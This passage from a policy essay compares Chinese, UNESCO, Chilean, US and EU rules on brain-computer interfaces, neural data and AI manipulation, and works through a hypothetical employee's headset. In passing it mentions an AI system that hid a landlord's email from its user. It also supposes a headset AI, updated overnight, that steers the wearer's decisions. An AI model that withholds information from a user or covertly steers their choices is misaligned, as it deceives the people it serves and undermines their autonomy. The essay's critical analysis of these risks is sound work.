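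In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued similar measures for AI. Zhu's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026) reports that these also cover human-machine fusion systems. Projects that have already met regulatory requirements in their field can skip the expert review, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026). This avoids duplication but assumes that the earlier regulator asked the same questions. It is too early to judge how strict the reviews are, because the ministry began piloting them in selected regions in May, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

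China's medical products regulator sorted BCIs into risk classes in June 2026. All implants are in the highest class, according to China Briefing, a consultancy's publication for foreign investors. Non-invasive devices that help stroke patients regain movement can be in a lower class, but those that use AI to decode the patient's intentions are in the highest because a misreading could cause injury.

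In China, a headset sold to sharpen a healthy person's thinking is not a medical device as long as the maker claims no medical benefit. The maker must label it "not for medical purposes", according to Wang (2026), in *NMPA rolls out guiding principles for brain-computer interface devices*. China therefore regulates AI more strictly when it helps a stroke patient than when the same kind of AI is meant to improve an office worker, because device law does not apply to the second use.

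A training schedule from Shanghai's drug regulator also lists a new technical standard for closed-loop implants, which sets out how to test whether an implanted stimulator senses and responds properly. A device could pass these tests and still pursue the wrong goal, like the system that hid the landlord's email from Ruth.

Officials seem to have become more cautious about enhancement. *Ethical Innovation in Neurotechnology* (Wang and Liu, 2025) reports that the 2024 text mildly encouraged non-medical enhancement, while the science ministry's 2025 guideline on medical research with neurotechnology stresses limits on it. Zhai Xiaomei, a member of the national ethics committee, told Wang and Liu that changing how people think or behave could threaten free will and personal identity.

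### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers brain data and other data that reveal mental states, such as eye movements and heart rate. That is sensible because an employer barred from reading a worker's EEG could otherwise learn much the same from a camera.

The national commissions for Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom summarise the text in a UNESCO brochure. By their summary, governments should make sure that neurotechnology at work is strictly voluntary and that workers actively opt in and can opt out at any time. Employers should not collect brain data outside working hours or share it outside the business without the worker's approval. Healthy children should not use the technology to improve their performance.

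UNESCO is much vaguer about closed loops. It asks governments to "address" the ethical questions raised by these and by nudging and marketing to people in their sleep, which leaves each government to work out the answers.

UNESCO's recommendation is also meant for companies and research organisations, but it is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. A worker therefore can't sue an employer for ignoring it. The United States, where Neuralink and Merge Labs are based, has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. The recommendation may still influence national laws, as such texts are meant to do.

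### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv case

Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to require the law to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. The amendment left the details to later legislation, but the Supreme Court acted on it before that legislation passed.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the change, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. The headset recorded his brain activity and stored the data on the company's servers, and he could not export his recordings without a paid licence. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymized the data before using them for research.

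In August 2023 the court ordered the company to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. It held that buying and using a headset does not count as consent to research, even if the data is anonymous. So Chile has enforced its protection against a foreign company, which has not happened with most of these rules.

It was a single case, though, and an easy one in some respects. Emotiv's headset only recorded brain activity, and the court did not have to decide whether a device had changed what Girardi wanted or whether the company had to restore a service it had switched off.

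### Neural data in American law

In the United States, several states have added brain data to their privacy laws. Colorado and California did so in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. The laws bind companies that handle residents' data, but each has gaps:

- Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses them, or intends to use them, to identify someone. A company that only wants to know a user's mood may escape it.
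- California lets people limit what companies do with their neural data, but doesn't generally require companies to ask first. It excludes conclusions drawn from other kinds of data, such as typing speed.
- Connecticut's law covers signals from the brain and spinal cord but not from the nerves in the rest of the body. Like Colorado's, it doesn't protect people in their role as employees.

None of these provisions seems to have led to a public penalty over neural data so far. They also cover only information, so a company that stimulated a user's brain without keeping any records would hardly conflict with them.

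Three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. As introduced, it would require the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies use neural data and to recommend rules. It would not directly give users any rights. The commission can already act against companies that deceive their customers, so a BCI maker that broke its own privacy promises could face action.

### Europe's ban on manipulation

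The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing the fear that an AI might steer its user. It bans AI that works below a person's awareness, or deliberately manipulates or deceives, if the AI also seriously impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as one way this could happen.

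Since 2 February 2025, the ban has applied to companies that supply AI in the EU and organisations that use it there. The maximum fine for breaking it is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban does not seem to have led to a fine over a brain device yet.

The Act's duties for high-risk AI, such as testing and human oversight, were postponed in 2026. They now apply from December 2027 to AI that manages workers, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

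The ban on manipulation is easier to apply to a single dramatic deception than to slow influence. If an implant made Ruth slightly more agreeable every month, she would have to show which decision it had changed and what harm followed, even though the company would hold most of the evidence.

### One overnight update

Daniel, a hypothetical colleague of Ruth's, has no illness, but he wears a headset that regulators approved for people with a sleep disorder. His employer also gives it to healthy staff, and it warns him when he is getting drowsy. One night the maker remotely replaces its AI model. The next morning the headset suggests which contracts to sign and sends a weak current through his scalp whenever his attention drops.

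The main laws would give him roughly these answers:

| Does the law require | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| New consent? | For a new use of his data, with an exception for staff management | Probably, for a new use of his data | Depends on the state |
| New testing? | Yes, if the new functions count as medical | Yes, for the stimulation | Probably, for the stimulation |
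| An exit without penalty? | Only in guidelines, for research participants | Partly, through data and labour law | No general right |
| Continued support? | No clear duty | Limited, mainly for consumers | No general duty |
| A named responsible party? | The company that registered the device | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, with limits on lawsuits |

The consent in the first row is mostly consent to the use of data. Under China's personal information law, a company that relies on consent must ask again when it changes the purpose or method of processing. European law has a similar rule. Neither rule was written for a device that starts to stimulate someone's brain, a change that matters to Daniel for reasons mostly unrelated to his data. European regulators also doubt that employees can consent freely, because it is hard to refuse an employer.

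The law works best on testing. In all three places, the maker of an approved medical device needs a new decision from the regulator or an approved assessor before making a change that could seriously affect safety. American law lets a company get planned AI updates approved in advance, but a new kind of brain stimulation would be hard to present as a planned update.

China's exception for non-medical products could let the maker offer the alertness function as a separate product for healthy people. The EU has largely closed this gap. Its device rules also cover equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull for non-medical reasons, and they put it in the highest risk class. The US Food and Drug Administration leaves low-risk wellness products alone but doesn't count electrical brain stimulation as low-risk.

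The contract suggestions would probably not have to be tested as a medical device anywhere, since signing contracts is not a medical function. They could still change Daniel's working life more than the headset's electrical current does. The EU bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't count tiredness as an emotion, so the headset may continue monitoring him for drowsiness.

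It is harder for Daniel to get out of using the headset. UNESCO would let him opt out at any time, but he can't enforce this. Under European law he can withdraw his consent to the data processing without suffering for it, though whether he keeps the same job depends on national labour law. Most American employees work at will, so an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid, and the law doesn't generally forbid dismissing someone for refusing a headset.

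If Daniel likes the old model and wants it back, no general rule in any of the three places entitles him to it. European sellers must supply consumers with the updates that keep a digital product working for as long as those consumers can reasonably expect. That duty doesn't help Daniel, because his employer was the buyer and updates caused his problem.

Responsibility is clearest if the headset's current injures Daniel. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and can hold a manufacturer liable for harm from updates under its control. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. In the United States, a 2008 Supreme Court ruling blocks many lawsuits over devices that went through the strictest form of federal approval. If Daniel signs a ruinous contract at the headset's suggestion, none of these laws makes clear whether he, his employer or the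 manufacturer is responsible.

Much of this could be fixed without settling what a mind is. A rule could require the user's consent before any update changes what a device does to the brain or makes it start advising the user. Security fixes would need an exception. The old version would stay available until the user agrees. It couldn't stay available forever, but even a year would give Daniel time to stop gradually.

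### Neurorights and their critics

Some lawyers and scientists think these gaps call for new human rights. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four in 2017: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Cognitive liberty means the freedom to use or refuse neurotechnology. A right to psychological continuity would protect people from having their identity changed without consent.

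Critics such as the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz reply that much of this protection already exists. Human rights treaties protect freedom of thought and private life, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to mental integrity. Listing the same protections again might suggest that the old rights don't cover the brain, and a long list of rights makes each one look less important.

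Both sides can cite the Emotiv case. The Chilean judges cited the constitutional amendment, but they also relied on the right to privacy and a law on medical research, so they might well have reached the same result without the amendment. But Girardi had a clear text to cite, and a court in a country without one could take years to decide that an old right applies to a headset.

In *Neural Rights Issues in Brain Computer Interfaces*, Yu and Feng argue that cultures understand mental privacy and the other neurorights differently, and that the world has no shared ethical framework. They recommend dialogue between countries, which is reasonable but slow.

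The main alternative is to extend the rights that people already have. In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), the American legal scholar Nita Farahany, a co-author of the fiduciary proposal, proposes reading privacy and freedom of thought as protecting cognitive liberty. This avoids the charge of duplication. But human rights treaties mainly bind governments, whereas Daniel's problem is with two companies. Courts have also said very little about freedom of thought, perhaps because until recently nobody could do much to interfere with thoughts directly.

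### Duties, limits and treaties

Fiduciary duties would require the companies that run the AI to act in the user's interest. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the main objection in 2019, after others had proposed such duties for social media companies. They argued that a company that makes its money by holding people's attention can't easily be loyal to both its shareholders and its users. Daniel's headset adds a third party, his employer, who pays for it and may want him alert when he would be better off going home, so the duty would help only if the law put the wearer first.

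Another option is to limit augmentation itself, as China's 2025 guideline does for research. This would protect healthy people from unnecessary risks and slow the competition that could push everyone to get a link. But the line between treatment and enhancement is hard to draw. The current that keeps Daniel alert could treat a colleague with a sleep disorder, and doctors can usually find a diagnosis for a tired patient who wants one.

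It may be better to regulate by use. *多应用场景下脑机接口热点伦理问题研究* (郑沄瑞 and 夏婷, 2025), an interview study, found that the main worries differ by use: safety and consent for treatment; identity, mental privacy and control over decisions for services; and responsibility and fairness for augmentation. Daniel's headset went from one of these uses to all three overnight, so a regulator would have to classify it by what it does now.

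Supporters of an international agreement point out that a country that sets limits can fall behind one that doesn't, which was the problem with racing between states. Nearly all the Chinese scientists who answered the 2020 survey favoured agreements on AI. But UNESCO's members needed about two years to negotiate a non-binding text. Inspectors can count missiles and could, with some effort, count implants, but they could hardly tell from outside whether a headset's software was treating its wearers or steering them.

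### When an employer insists

Employers can pressure people to merge with AI without ordering them to, for example by promoting the colleagues who wear a headset or setting targets that only wearers reach. UNESCO wants governments to prohibit such implicit pressure too, but the pressure would be hard to prove in any one case.

American law has two useful precedents. In 2006 Wisconsin made it illegal to require anyone to have a microchip implanted, and several other states have similar laws. These laws were aimed at identification chips and would not protect Daniel, because his headset is removable, not implanted. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 generally forbids employers even to ask for a worker's genetic information. A similar rule for brain links would let people stay unlinked without having to explain why.

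Such a rule would need exceptions. A paralysed employee may want her employer to know about her implant so that it can adapt her computer. Monitoring a lorry driver's drowsiness might also prevent deaths, and banning it just because it uses brain signals would be a mistake. But a warning light in the cab is enough for that, without giving the employer a year of recordings or changing how the driver feels about working another shift.

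### When an officer insists

Soldiers have much less protection. The EU's AI Act excludes AI used only for military purposes. UNESCO promotes the peaceful use of neurotechnology, and the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) lists military use among the risks, but neither gives a soldier a right to refuse.

General Liu Guozhi's former commission, the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, was one of the ten bodies behind China's 2023 ethics measures. The army's research leadership has therefore at least formally endorsed rules on fusion systems. But the measures leave national security and state secrets to other laws, so outsiders are unlikely to learn how a military review went.

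The United States has faced the question of when its armed forces may make soldiers take drugs. Before the Gulf War of 1991, regulators let the armed forces give soldiers an experimental pill against nerve gas without their consent. Congress later allowed only the president to waive consent in such cases. In 2004 a federal judge stopped the armed forces' compulsory anthrax vaccination because regulators had not properly approved the vaccine for that purpose. Regulators then approved it, and the armed forces made it compulsory again for many troops.

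A court might treat brain surgery differently from an injection. But a headset is less intrusive than either, and armies already give pilots stimulants to keep them awake. If regulators approved Daniel's headset for keeping healthy people alert, civilians would gain a tested product, but a soldier who didn't want to wear it would lose one of her best arguments for refusing.
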